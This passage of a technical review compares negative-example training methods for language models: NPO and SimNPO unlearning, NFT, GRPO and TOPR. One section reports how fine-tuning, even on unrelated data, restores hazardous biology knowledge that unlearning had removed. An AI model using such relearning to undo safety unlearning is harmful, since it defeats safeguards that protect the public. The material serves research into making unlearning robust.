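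The SimNPO paper also criticises NPO's behaviour early in training. NPO's weights all start at 1, so its first epoch resembles gradient ascent, and utility fell further in the early epochs than under SimNPO. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) is more favourable, finding that NPO's weights tend to be larger for examples whose removal does less harm to retained data, though they are wrong more often early in training.

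SimNPO's weighting has a weakness too, because it strongly lowers the probability of any likely sentence, whether the model memorised it or anyone could predict it from the question. Only a comparison with the retrained model could distinguish these cases. Both NPO and SimNPO also apply one weight to an entire output, as *CALIBURN* observes, so neither can target the name or date that the model should forget.

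### Forgetting and usefulness side by side

Fan and colleagues compared the methods on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. MUSE measures how well a model forgets BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, here in biology, and has no retrained model for comparison. Each cell below gives the measure of forgetting, then the measure of usefulness, for which higher is always better. Every NPO and SimNPO result comes from training with a retain term.

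| Test (forgetting / usefulness) | Original | Retrained | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU 5% (forget quality / utility) | 0.00 / 0.62 | 1.00 / 0.62 | 0.79 / 0.57 | 0.99 / 0.58 |
| TOFU 10% (forget quality / utility) | 0.00 / 0.62 | 1.00 / 0.62 | 0.29 / 0.55 | 0.45 / 0.62 |
| MUSE News (knowledge of removed / retained text) | 62.9 / 54.3 | 33.3 / 53.8 | 56.9 / 37.6 | 44.8 / 39.7 |
| MUSE Books (removed text recited / knowledge of retained text) | 99.6 / 67.0 | 14.3 / 74.5 | 0.0 / 23.7 | 0.0 / 48.3 |
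| WMDP (% correct on hazardous biology / general knowledge) | 65 / 59 | – | 26 / 44 | 26 / 48 |

SimNPO did at least as well as NPO on every measure in the table. The differences on TOFU are hard to interpret, because once a p-value is well above 0.05, raising it further is little evidence of better forgetting. The clearest gain is on the Harry Potter books, where SimNPO kept twice as much of the knowledge it was meant to retain as NPO did. For that test, though, Fan and colleagues tuned SimNPO's settings but used the benchmark's settings for NPO, so part of the gain may come from tuning.

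NPO and SimNPO still did considerable damage. On the news articles, the models lost more than a quarter of the knowledge they were supposed to keep, yet retained more knowledge of the removed articles than the retrained model had. On the books, both methods removed too much, pushing the score for reciting the text below the retrained model's 14.3. On WMDP, a method called RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representation of hazardous text, kept general knowledge at 57%, with 32% correct on the hazardous questions. RMU changes only three layers, while NPO and SimNPO change the whole network.

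Later comparisons disagree about SimNPO. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, ranked it first of eight methods, though they caution that the ranking procedure has limitations. *Unlearning That Lasts* reports that models trained with SimNPO often drift far from the original model and lose much of their usefulness, even with a retain term, and attributes this to the absence of any term that limits the drift. NPO's reference model does not limit this drift either, because it appears only in the weights on forget-set examples and does not constrain the model on other prompts. Tuning probably explains some of the disagreement, since *EvoMU* (2026) found that different settings gave SimNPO a range of trade-offs between forgetting and usefulness.

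### Whether the removed content returns

A model can stop producing a fact but still retain it. Researchers test for this by fine-tuning the unlearned model on part of the forget set and measuring how quickly the rest comes back. When Fan and colleagues did this with a fifth of the TOFU forget set, SimNPO's forget quality stayed higher than NPO's and declined more slowly. NPO was especially vulnerable when the relearning data consisted of the shortest answers.

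That advantage has not held everywhere. In *EvoMU*, 1,000 training steps on a fifth of the WMDP forget set quickly restored the hazardous knowledge in both the NPO and the SimNPO models. Models trained with the paper's own losses, which were found by automated search, resisted for about 800 steps before reaching a similar level. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that a little over 100 steps could reverse NPO's unlearning of the MUSE news articles. *LACUNA* (2026), which tests the unlearning of personal details such as email addresses, found SimNPO among the most resistant methods, but some profiles still leaked. Almost the same profiles leaked under another strong method, so some facts may be harder to remove.

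Relearning tests of this kind show the model some of the forgotten text, and any model would learn from it, so the fair comparison is with a retrained model given the same text. Dorna and colleagues made that comparison on TOFU and found that many unlearned models picked up the knowledge faster than the retrained one, which suggests that traces of it had remained.

Fine-tuning on unrelated data avoids this problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, removed hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B with either NPO or RMU, then trained the models on school maths or news classification. Neither dataset teaches biology, yet both models regained the hazardous knowledge as training continued. The RMU model had forgotten more at first but regained the knowledge faster. A developer who unlearns first and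 then fine-tunes the model for a product could therefore undo the unlearning by accident.

*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) suggests why relearning part of a forget set brings back the rest. Unlearning may create one shared mechanism that suppresses the whole set, and fine-tuning on any part of the set would then disable that mechanism. This is plausible for NPO and SimNPO because both losses fall as the text becomes less probable, regardless of what changes inside the network, and suppressing an answer may take a smaller change than erasing the knowledge behind it.

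Forgetting may be less likely to last when it causes more collateral damage. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) applied the same relearning attack to 50 unlearning runs. Forgetting achieved before the loss on retained data had risen by 0.1% survived the attack, but the attack usually reversed forgetting achieved after that point. By that standard, relearning would probably reverse most of the forgetting in the MUSE and WMDP results above, because it came with a large loss of usefulness.

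## Negative-aware fine-tuning: learning from a model's own wrong answers

In maths training, the model writes its own bad examples, whereas in unlearning they are documents from elsewhere. A checking program marks every answer the model samples, so the developer also knows how often the model is right. Negative-aware fine-tuning, or *NFT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), uses this success rate to build a bounded loss for wrong answers.

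### The old policy as a mixture

Let $r$ be the chance that the old policy answers a question correctly (a different quantity from the implied reward $r_\theta$). Let $\pi^{+}$ be the distribution of its correct answers and $\pi^{-}$ that of its wrong ones. Then

$$\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) = r\,\pi^{+}(y \mid x) + (1-r)\,\pi^{-}(y \mid x)$$

For the prompt with four possible answers, $r$ is 0.60. The two parts are the distributions that control tokens would learn for this prompt. A and B each have probability 0.50 in $\pi^{+}$, while C has probability 0.875 and D has 0.125 in $\pi^{-}$.

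NFT trains the policy towards $\pi^{+}$, which is also the target of rejection fine-tuning. Since $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $r$ are known, a guess at $\pi^{+}$ implies a guess at $\pi^{-}$. Solving the equation for $\pi^{-}$ and putting the policy in place of $\pi^{+}$ gives what Chen and colleagues call the implicit negative policy:

$$\pi_\theta^{-}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) - r\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{1-r}$$

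This is a formula and not a second network. NFT applies the ordinary likelihood loss to it, using the wrong answers as demonstrations. The only way to raise a wrong answer's probability under the implicit policy is to lower it under $\pi_\theta$. With $\rho = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$, and after subtracting a constant that makes both losses zero at the start, the loss on one answer is

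$$L_{\text{NFT}} = \begin{cases} -\log \rho & \text{if } y \text{ is correct} \\[4pt] -\log \dfrac{1 - r\rho}{1-r} & \text{if } y \text{ is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The table tracks the loss on C. The last column shows how strongly one sample of C pushes down its own log-likelihood. With the plain loss $L^{-}$, this strength would always be 1.

| Policy's probability of C | Implicit probability of C | Loss on C | Push |
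|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 1.03 | 6.0 |
| 0.35 (start) | 0.35 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.175 | 0.61 | −0.56 | 0.43 |
| 0.035 | 0.82 | −0.85 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.875 | −0.92 | 0 |

Even if the policy stops producing C altogether, the implicit probability rises only to 0.875, so the loss never falls more than 0.92 below its starting value. NFT's loss on wrong answers saturates and, unlike PMPO's loss, needs no KL term to keep it bounded.

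In the other direction, the loss becomes infinite when the policy's probability for C reaches 0.583 (0.35/0.60). A distribution that gives C a higher probability could not make up 60% of a mixture in which C appears only 35% of the time.

Chen and colleagues prove that training on wrong answers alone leads to $\pi^{+}$, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. They assume that the implicit policy is a valid distribution, but the loss on wrong answers doesn't guarantee that. In the example, this loss reaches its minimum whenever C and D have probability zero, so a model that always gives A minimizes it, even though its implicit probability of A is −0.75. The loss on correct answers brings A and B to 0.50 each.

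### Tokens, clipping and hard questions

The probability of a long answer is too unstable to use directly. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 21,000 times more likely. Chen and colleagues therefore compute $\rho$ for each token separately and add up the losses. They estimate $r$ as the share of correct answers among the 16 they sample for each question.

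The token-level version is an approximation. The mixture equation holds for single tokens when it uses the chance of success from that point in the answer, which can drop to almost zero after a serious mistake. NFT instead uses the question's overall success rate at every token, so the proof doesn't cover the loss that Chen and colleagues train with.

The fraction inside the logarithm can also become negative. On a question with a success rate of 0.9, this happens as soon as a token in a wrong answer becomes about 11% more likely. When the fraction falls below a floor $\epsilon$, NFT replaces it with $\epsilon$ but still lets the gradient through. The push is then as strong as it would be at $\epsilon$, so a low floor allows very strong penalties. Chen and colleagues found that a floor close to zero reduced accuracy, and they set $\epsilon$ to 1, the fraction's value at the start. In the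 first row of the table, this floor would cut the push from 6.0 to 2.1.

NFT also multiplies each question's loss by a weight that is larger for hard questions. Weights of $1-r$ and $\sqrt{(1-r)/r}$ worked about equally well, and both beat a constant weight. The main experiments use $1-r$, which gives a correct answer an initial push of $1-r$ and a wrong one an initial push of $r$. NFT therefore penalises mistakes mainly on questions the model usually gets right.

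NFT skips questions whose 16 answers are all right or all wrong. When $r$ is zero, the loss on a wrong answer is zero regardless of the policy. The model therefore learns nothing from questions it never solves, as in rejection fine-tuning.

### Why one model is enough

The loss includes the old policy, but NFT keeps only one model in memory. The loss uses the old policy's probabilities only for the tokens in the sampled answers, and the model already computes these when it generates the answers. The developer stores one probability per token and then trains the same model. After the next batch of answers, new probabilities replace the old ones.

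This works because the answers come from the model that is about to be trained. If the wrong answers came from another source, a developer would have to run the old policy over them to get its probabilities. The developer would also lack the success rate, and the wrong answers would no longer follow $\pi^{-}$, so the derivation would fail even with the right probabilities.

### Equivalence with GRPO

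Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group. The result is the advantage, the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is $r$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{r(1-r)}$, so the advantages are

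$$A^{+} = \sqrt{\frac{1-r}{r}}, \qquad A^{-} = -\sqrt{\frac{r}{1-r}}$$

GRPO then minimises the following loss, summed over tokens, where $A$ is the answer's advantage and $\kappa$ sets how far a token's probability may move:

$$L_{\text{GRPO}} = -\sum_t \min\!\big[\rho_t A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\kappa,\, 1+\kappa)\,A\big]$$

Chen and colleagues leave out GRPO's original KL penalty, since later work found it unnecessary. At the first gradient step on a new batch, every $\rho_t$ is 1, and GRPO multiplies the gradient of each token's log-likelihood by the advantage. NFT multiplies it by the question's weight for a correct answer, and by that weight times $-r/(1-r)$ for a wrong one. If the weight is $\sqrt{(1-r)/r}$, these factors equal $A^{+}$ and $A^{-}$, so the two methods have identical gradients. With a weight of $1-r$, NFT matches Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard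 deviation.

| Correct answers out of 16 | Dr. GRPO: correct | Dr. GRPO: wrong | GRPO: correct | GRPO: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | −0.06 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.06 | −0.94 | 0.26 | −3.87 |

The equivalence holds only in strictly on-policy training, with one gradient step per batch. Chen and colleagues took 16 steps on each batch, and the methods can differ after the first. GRPO stops training on a correct token once its probability has risen by more than the limit, and on a wrong token once its probability has fallen by more than the limit. NFT has no such cut-off. If a wrong token has become half as likely and $r$ is 0.60, NFT still pushes its log-likelihood down at 29% of the starting strength. If a wrong token has become more likely, the two methods treat it the same way when $\epsilon = 1$ and their weights match.

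NVIDIA, where several of the researchers work, argues on the project's page that reinforcement learning has no inherent advantage in self-improvement, and that the gap between it and supervised methods comes from the use of wrong answers. The derivation supports the more modest reading that NFT uses a supervised method to arrive at the gradient of a reinforcement learning algorithm, so the two should produce similar results. Whether the loss includes wrong answers matters more than whether the method is called supervised or reinforcement learning.

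### What the wrong answers add

If NFT and rejection fine-tuning have the same target, it is not obvious why the wrong answers should help. With enough samples, they wouldn't change the first step. For example, if 100 answers exactly match the starting probabilities, there are 30 A, 30 B, 35 C and 5 D. Rejection fine-tuning then raises the logits of A and B by 12 each and lowers C's by 21 and D's by 3. NFT with a weight of $1-r$ makes the same four changes.

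Small samples are different. Suppose the model writes only five answers, and they happen to be A, A, A, C and C.

| Push on the logit of | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection fine-tuning | +2.10 | −0.90 | −1.05 | −0.15 |
| NFT, weight $1-r$ | +1.20 | 0 | −1.20 | 0 |

Rejection fine-tuning lowers B's logit, even though B is correct, because B wasn't in the sample. Under NFT, the upward pushes on the three correct answers total 1.2, and so do the downward pushes on the two wrong ones. Their side effects on the other logits therefore cancel, and B's logit doesn't change.

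This is probably part of the reason that, in experiments by Chen and colleagues, rejection fine-tuning tended to make the model's outputs less varied over time, as measured by entropy, while NFT and DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, made them more varied. A model whose outputs stay more varied can keep finding correct answers in later rounds.

### Results on mathematics

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on DAPO-Math-17k, a public set of maths questions whose answers are whole numbers. In each round, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 questions. A run lasted 320 rounds, or more than 5,000 gradient steps. Rejection fine-tuning also used fresh samples in every round, so it was a stronger baseline than sampling and filtering once. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six maths benchmarks.

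| Training | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| DPO, extended to groups of answers | 48.9 | – |
| GRPO | 49.5 | – |
| Dr. GRPO | 49.8 | – |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |

NFT beat rejection fine-tuning by 3.4 points at 7 billion parameters and by 6.4 at 32 billion. It was level with DAPO at both sizes. NFT also beat GRPO, but that result is weaker evidence about the loss, because the NFT and DAPO runs replaced questions whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong, and the GRPO runs did not. GRPO got more rounds so that training took about as long.

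The comparison with rejection fine-tuning is cleaner. Rejection fine-tuning was run with the NFT code, with the loss on wrong answers set to zero. It gave every question the same weight, while NFT used $1-r$. The calculation with 100 answers shows that the two methods take the same average first step with these weights, so the gap probably comes from the wrong answers.

The benefit of NFT varied between benchmarks. At 7 billion parameters, NFT scored 88.5% on the AMC 2023 competition against 79.7% for rejection fine-tuning, but rejection fine-tuning scored higher on AIME 2024, with 33.7% to NFT's 32.0%. At 32 billion, the largest gap was on AIME 2025, where NFT scored 31.5% and rejection fine-tuning 19.1%.

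Chen and colleagues estimate that correct answers alone supply about 80% of the total gain at 32 billion parameters, and wrong answers the other 20%. This is consistent with the table, where rejection fine-tuning gained 23.2 points and NFT gained 29.6. The 20% measures only what wrong answers add when the model already trains on correct ones. Wrong answers by themselves might achieve much more than 20% of the gain.

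They also suggest that wrong answers matter more in larger models, perhaps because a large model has already memorised what it can learn by imitation. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, and these two differ in more than size. The smaller one had extra training in mathematics beforehand, and its answers were limited to about 4,000 tokens, compared with 16,000 for the larger one. Chen and colleagues report repeated runs only for the smaller model, with three or four per method.

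### Other comparisons with training on correct answers only

Other researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from correct answers alone. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds that rejection fine-tuning on fresh samples is competitive with GRPO. It attributes GRPO's main advantage to dropping questions on which every answer is wrong. Dropping those questions can't explain the NFT result, since Chen and colleagues also dropped them for rejection fine-tuning. The two papers' findings are otherwise compatible, because rejection fine-tuning trailed GRPO by only 1.2 points in Chen and colleagues' 7B experiments.

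Chaudhry (2026) found a much larger gap in *Is it RL or Data?*, after training Qwen3-4B-Base on at most 100 questions of one artificial kind. Each question gives a range of whole numbers and a list of operations, and asks for the result. Rejection fine-tuning used answers sampled once from the starting model and the best of nine settings for each set of questions, while GRPO used one untuned recipe.

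| Training questions | Rejection fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 |
| Mixed difficulty | 69.6 | 78.8 |
| Mixed, keeping only those the model sometimes solves | 66.9 | 77.8 |

The starting model scored 67.3%, so rejection fine-tuning barely improved it. Keeping only the questions with both right and wrong answers, as GRPO does implicitly, didn't help either. Most of GRPO's gain with mixed questions came from hard questions, which supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers in the rejection fine-tuning data.

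Training on wrong answers is one of several possible causes of this gap. GRPO also drew fresh samples 300 times. When Chaudhry let rejection fine-tuning draw new samples in each of three rounds, its score on the restricted set rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap to GRPO. The remaining 70% combines the effects of training on wrong answers, sampling more often, using a higher learning rate and drawing more samples. The experiment also did not test rejection fine-tuning with a limit on correct answers per question, which might have helped with the hard questions.

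*Aletheia* (2026), which trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to verify code, separates the two factors better. At every model size, a version of GRPO that used wrong answers but only partly fresh samples beat training on only correct answers with entirely fresh samples, so for this task, using wrong answers helped more than keeping all the samples fresh.

Wrong answers need a suitable loss to be useful. In *RIFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues also train on all of a model's own answers. They report that simply multiplying the SFT loss by a reward makes training collapse, because a negative reward leaves the loss unbounded. According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), RIFT gives every correct answer the same positive reward and every wrong one the same negative reward. How strongly NFT pushes down a wrong answer's probability depends instead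 on the model's success rate on the question and on how far that probability has already fallen.

### Images and robots

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, adapted the method to image generators that start from random noise and remove it in steps. As with diffusion language models, the exact probability of an output is out of reach, so the NFT loss doesn't apply directly. The network does predict a velocity $v$, the direction between the image and the noise, and ordinary training minimises the squared error of that prediction. DiffusionNFT keeps the squared error and builds two implicit predictions from the old and the new network:

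$$v^{+} = (1-\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} + \beta\, v_\theta, \qquad v^{-} = (1+\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} - \beta\, v_\theta$$

Good images train $v^{+}$ and bad images train $v^{-}$. Since $v_\theta$ appears in $v^{-}$ with a minus sign, fitting $v^{-}$ to the bad images moves the network away from them.

*Reward Score Matching* (2026) rewrites this loss in a form that shows what the old network is for. Apart from terms that training can't change, the loss on an image with true velocity $v$ is

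$$\beta c\,\lVert v_\theta - v \rVert^2 + \beta(\beta - c)\,\lVert v_\theta - v_{\text{old}} \rVert^2$$

where $c$ works out as 1 for a good image and −1 for a bad one. With $\beta = 1$, a good image gives weights of 1 and 0. The old network drops out, leaving ordinary imitation. A bad image gives weights of −1 and 2. The loss pushes the network away from the bad image without limit, but the pull back towards the old network is twice as strong, so the sum has a minimum. Without the old network, the loss on a bad image would have none.

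Zheng and colleagues trained the 2.5-billion-parameter model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Its score on GenEval, which tests whether an image contains the objects and arrangement described in the prompt, rose from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 steps. FlowGRPO, a version of GRPO for such models, reached 0.95 after more than 5,000 steps. When Zheng and colleagues removed the loss on bad images, rewards collapsed almost immediately. The effect is much weaker in language models, where training on correct answers alone still works well.

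The memory saving doesn't carry over to images. Training adds new noise to each stored image, and computing the loss requires the old network's prediction for that noisy version. The prediction can't be saved when the model generates the image because the noisy version doesn't exist yet, so the developer keeps a second set of weights for the old network. This set can be small if training changes only an adapter, a set of extra weights added to a frozen network. VeRL-Omni, a public training framework, supports the method by keeping an old adapter and updating it at intervals.

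How quickly the old weights followed the new ones affected both the speed and the stability of training. Replacing them completely after every round gave fast early progress, but training then became unstable and could collapse. Updating them very slowly kept training stable but took too long. Zheng and colleagues got the best balance by letting the old weights follow closely at first and more slowly later. *π-StepNFT* (2026) has since extended the approach to robot control, where the model generates movements in a similar way and the probability of a finished action is also hard to compute.

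## Penalising wrong answers in reinforcement learning: fresh samples and stored ones

NFT and GRPO train on right and wrong answers together, so their results don't show what each kind would do alone. Zhu and colleagues trained some models only on right answers and others only on wrong ones, drawing fresh samples from each model in every round.

### Correct-only and wrong-only training

They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, with the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. In each round the model wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 problems, and a checking program gave every answer a reward of +1 or −1. Correct-only training, which the paper calls positive sample reinforcement, drops the wrong answers. Wrong-only training, or negative sample reinforcement, drops the correct ones. For one prompt, the two losses are

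$$L_{\text{correct}} = -\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{wrong}} = \sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The main measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is correct. An estimate from only $k$ answers would be noisy. Zhu and colleagues therefore sampled $n = 256$ answers per problem from the 7B model, counted the $c$ correct ones, and computed the chance that a random choice of $k$ answers includes a correct one:

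$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

A problem with one correct answer among the 256 adds 0.004 to the sum for pass@1 but 1 to the sum for pass@256. Pass@1 measures how reliably the model answers correctly, and pass@256 measures whether it can still find a correct answer in 256 attempts. The table gives both for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent.

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 | AMC 2023, k = 1 | AMC 2023, k = 256 |
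|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Both, correct weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Penalising wrong answers, without training on any correct ones, raised pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points and did not lower pass@256. Training only on correct answers raised pass@1 by 10.9 points, but left the model worse than the base model when both had several attempts. It solved 78.3% of MATH problems within two attempts, compared with 76.0% for the base model, but 81.6% within four, compared with 83.7%.

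The competition results support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the gap between 43.3% and 53.3% is three problems. Its answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a model with 256 attempts will sometimes guess one correctly.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in its non-thinking mode, in which it answers without the long reasoning it writes in thinking mode. Wrong-only training raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0% and GRPO to 93.9%, close to the 94.5% that the model reached in thinking mode before this training. Correct-only training did not improve the model and made it significantly worse on MATH and AMC 2023. The penalties probably taught the model little that was new, since it already had the skill in thinking mode.

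### Why correct-only and wrong-only training differ

The probabilities of all the correct and wrong answers to a prompt add up to one, so $L_{\text{wrong}} = 1 + L_{\text{correct}}$ and the two losses have the same gradient. If eight samples could match the starting probabilities of the four-answer example exactly, training on either loss would raise the logits of A and B by 0.96 each and lower C's by 1.68 and D's by 0.24.

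The differences in the table must therefore come from departures from the exact gradient, such as the small number of samples and the several gradient steps on each batch. Suppose, for example, that the eight samples are four A, one B and three C. Correct-only training raises A's logit by 2.5 and lowers B's by 0.5, although B is also correct. Wrong-only training raises both by 0.9, and would do so whichever correct answers had been sampled.

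This difference persists after the model has learned to solve a problem. Correct-only training keeps raising the probability of whichever correct answers it samples, so chance alone can eventually eliminate B. Wrong-only training has no wrong answers to train on once the model always solves the problem, so it does not reduce the remaining variety. Entropy measurements on held-out problems fit this account. Entropy stayed close to the base model's under wrong-only training and fell quickly under correct-only training, with PPO and GRPO in between.

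### Why the penalty fades on fresh samples

Training on fresh samples penalises C only when the current model writes it. If C now has probability $p$, samples of C push its logit down by $p(1-p)$ on average. Samples stored from the starting model contain C at its old rate of 0.35, so the average push is $0.35(1-p)$.

| Current probability of C | Average push, fresh samples | Average push, stored samples |
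|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.34 |
| 0.0035 | 0.003 | 0.35 |

With fresh samples, the model produces a wrong answer less often as its probability falls, so the push against that answer fades too. The plain loss $L^{-}$ has no lower bound on a fixed dataset, but on fresh samples it has the same gradient as the total probability of wrong answers, which cannot fall below zero.

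This is why wrong-only training could work without a KL term. According to the paper's appendix, Zhu and colleagues left the term out of both the correct-only and the wrong-only runs because they found that these runs performed better without it. The PPO and GRPO runs had a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, so they differ from the other runs in more than which answers they train on. All the runs clipped the probability ratios to between 0.8 and 1.2, which requires only the old policy's probabilities, and had an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.0001.

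Despite this fading, training only on wrong answers noticeably lowered performance over hundreds of gradient steps. Weighted-REINFORCE, the variant in the last row of the first table, gives correct answers a reward of 0.1 and wrong ones −1, and its performance did not decline in this way. It also had the best or joint best score on AIME 2025 at every number of attempts above one. A small amount of imitation thus seems enough to stabilise training with penalties, at least in runs of this length.

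### Dependence on the starting model and the task

A penalty can only redistribute probability among answers the model already gives. Suppose a weaker model gives the correct answer 1% of the time, one mistake 60% of the time, and another mistake 39% of the time. A step against the first mistake raises the second mistake's logit 39 times as much as the correct answer's, so the model mostly exchanges one mistake for the other. Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, which are known for strong mathematical reasoning, and recommend the weighted variant for models with strong prior knowledge.

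The result also depends on what counts as wrong. *EAPO* (2026) repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B on open-ended questions, which have no single correct answer. On one test set, a language model judge scored the model trained on good answers 0.783 and the one trained on bad answers 0.544. In another set of results the gap was smaller, at 0.738 against 0.702, and GRPO scored highest with 0.744. The model trained on bad answers overlapped more with the wording of the reference answers (0.327 against 0.293). Avoiding bad answers may be less useful when a good answer needs more than being free of errors.

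*ResRL* (2026) argues that heavier penalties also suppress content that wrong answers share with correct ones. Its method compares the network's internal representations of wrong and correct answers and penalises only the part of a wrong answer's representation that the correct ones don't account for.

The strongest evidence against weighting failures heavily comes from programming. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B and a 32-billion-parameter code model on 25,000 competitive programming problems, and varied the weight on failures relative to successes. Extra weight on failures kept entropy high and brought fast early gains, much as in the mathematics runs. Later, the reward and pass@100 fell, and GRPO with balanced weights caught up.

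In their runs, entropy did not correlate with pass@100. A model can spread its probability over many tokens without finding more ways to solve a problem. The high entropy under wrong-only training is therefore weak evidence of useful variety, and the pass@256 scores are better evidence.

Decugis and colleagues traced the decline to changes in the model's weights. When failures counted more heavily in training, up to 90% of the change in the 7B model was in its output layer, and 78–96% of that layer's change lay along a single direction. With balanced weighting, the output layer accounted for less than 10% of the change, and a single direction for about 61% of that layer's change. They argue that failed programs differ so much from one another that their effects mostly cancel, leaving only a shared push against tokens that aren't code. This push helps quickly but soon yields little further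 improvement.

### Why developers use stored samples

Strictly fresh sampling takes a lot of compute, because the developer must discard every batch after one gradient step. It can also be slow. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, note that grading an answer can take minutes or hours when it involves running code, using the web or asking a person. Most large systems therefore train on answers from a somewhat older version of the model.

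Stored correct answers can even have an advantage over fresh ones. If the model stops producing a valid line of reasoning, reweighting fresh samples can't bring it back, because they no longer contain it. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) addresses this by storing varied correct answers from the starting model and training on them again later. In the four-answer example, training on a stored copy of B would restore it after chance had eliminated it.

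Penalising stored wrong answers is more dangerous than penalising fresh ones, because the push shown in the right-hand column of the earlier table never fades. Le Roux and colleagues used plain REINFORCE to train Llama 3 8B on stored answers to school maths problems, with a reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, and by the end of training the model's outputs were overwhelmingly degenerate.

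### Tapered importance weights

The standard correction is importance sampling, which multiplies the gradient for each stored answer by $\rho = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$. When the probability of C has fallen from 0.35 to 0.035, $\rho$ is 0.1, and the push of 0.34 shrinks to 0.034, the same as with fresh samples.

Importance sampling has two problems. As with NFT, the ratio for a long answer can become enormous. And a correct answer that has become rare gets a weight near zero, just when it most needs reinforcement. Tapered off-policy REINFORCE, or TOPR, by Le Roux and colleagues, avoids both by treating right and wrong answers differently:

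$$\nabla J_{\text{TOPR}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[w(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad w(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R(y) > 0 \\ \min(\rho, 1) & \text{if } R(y) < 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $R(y)$ is the reward. The table sets this rule beside the alternatives.

| Method | Weight if correct | Weight if wrong | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on correct answers | 1 | 0 | ignores the wrong answers |
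| Plain REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | unbounded loss |
| Importance sampling | ρ | ρ | very noisy, and slow on rare correct answers |
| Truncated importance sampling | min(ρ, 1) | min(ρ, 1) | slow on rare correct answers |
| TOPR | 1 | min(ρ, 1) | none of these |

The matching loss on a wrong answer is $\rho$ when $\rho$ is below 1, and $1 + \log\rho$ above that. It reaches its minimum of zero when the model no longer produces the answer, so the penalty saturates. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the weight must be able to fall to zero. Even a floor of 0.01 would make the loss unbounded again.

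The ratio $\rho$ applies to the whole answer, so the penalty on a long answer fades quickly. If each of 200 tokens becomes 2% less likely, $\rho$ falls to 0.018. This probably also keeps the ordinary words and correct steps in a wrong solution from becoming much less likely, since the penalty is almost gone by the time each token's probability has fallen slightly.

For the main experiment, Llama 3 8B wrote 16 answers to each of the 7,473 training questions in GSM8K. The model then trained on them in a single pass, with no KL term. TOPR reached the highest accuracy, followed by DPO. PPO soon stopped improving, because it ignores answers whose probability has moved outside its clipping range. SFT on the correct answers alone was stable but reached substantially lower accuracy than TOPR. TOPR's gains were largest on questions the model had rarely or never solved. On MATH, TOPR nearly doubled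 the base model's pass@1.

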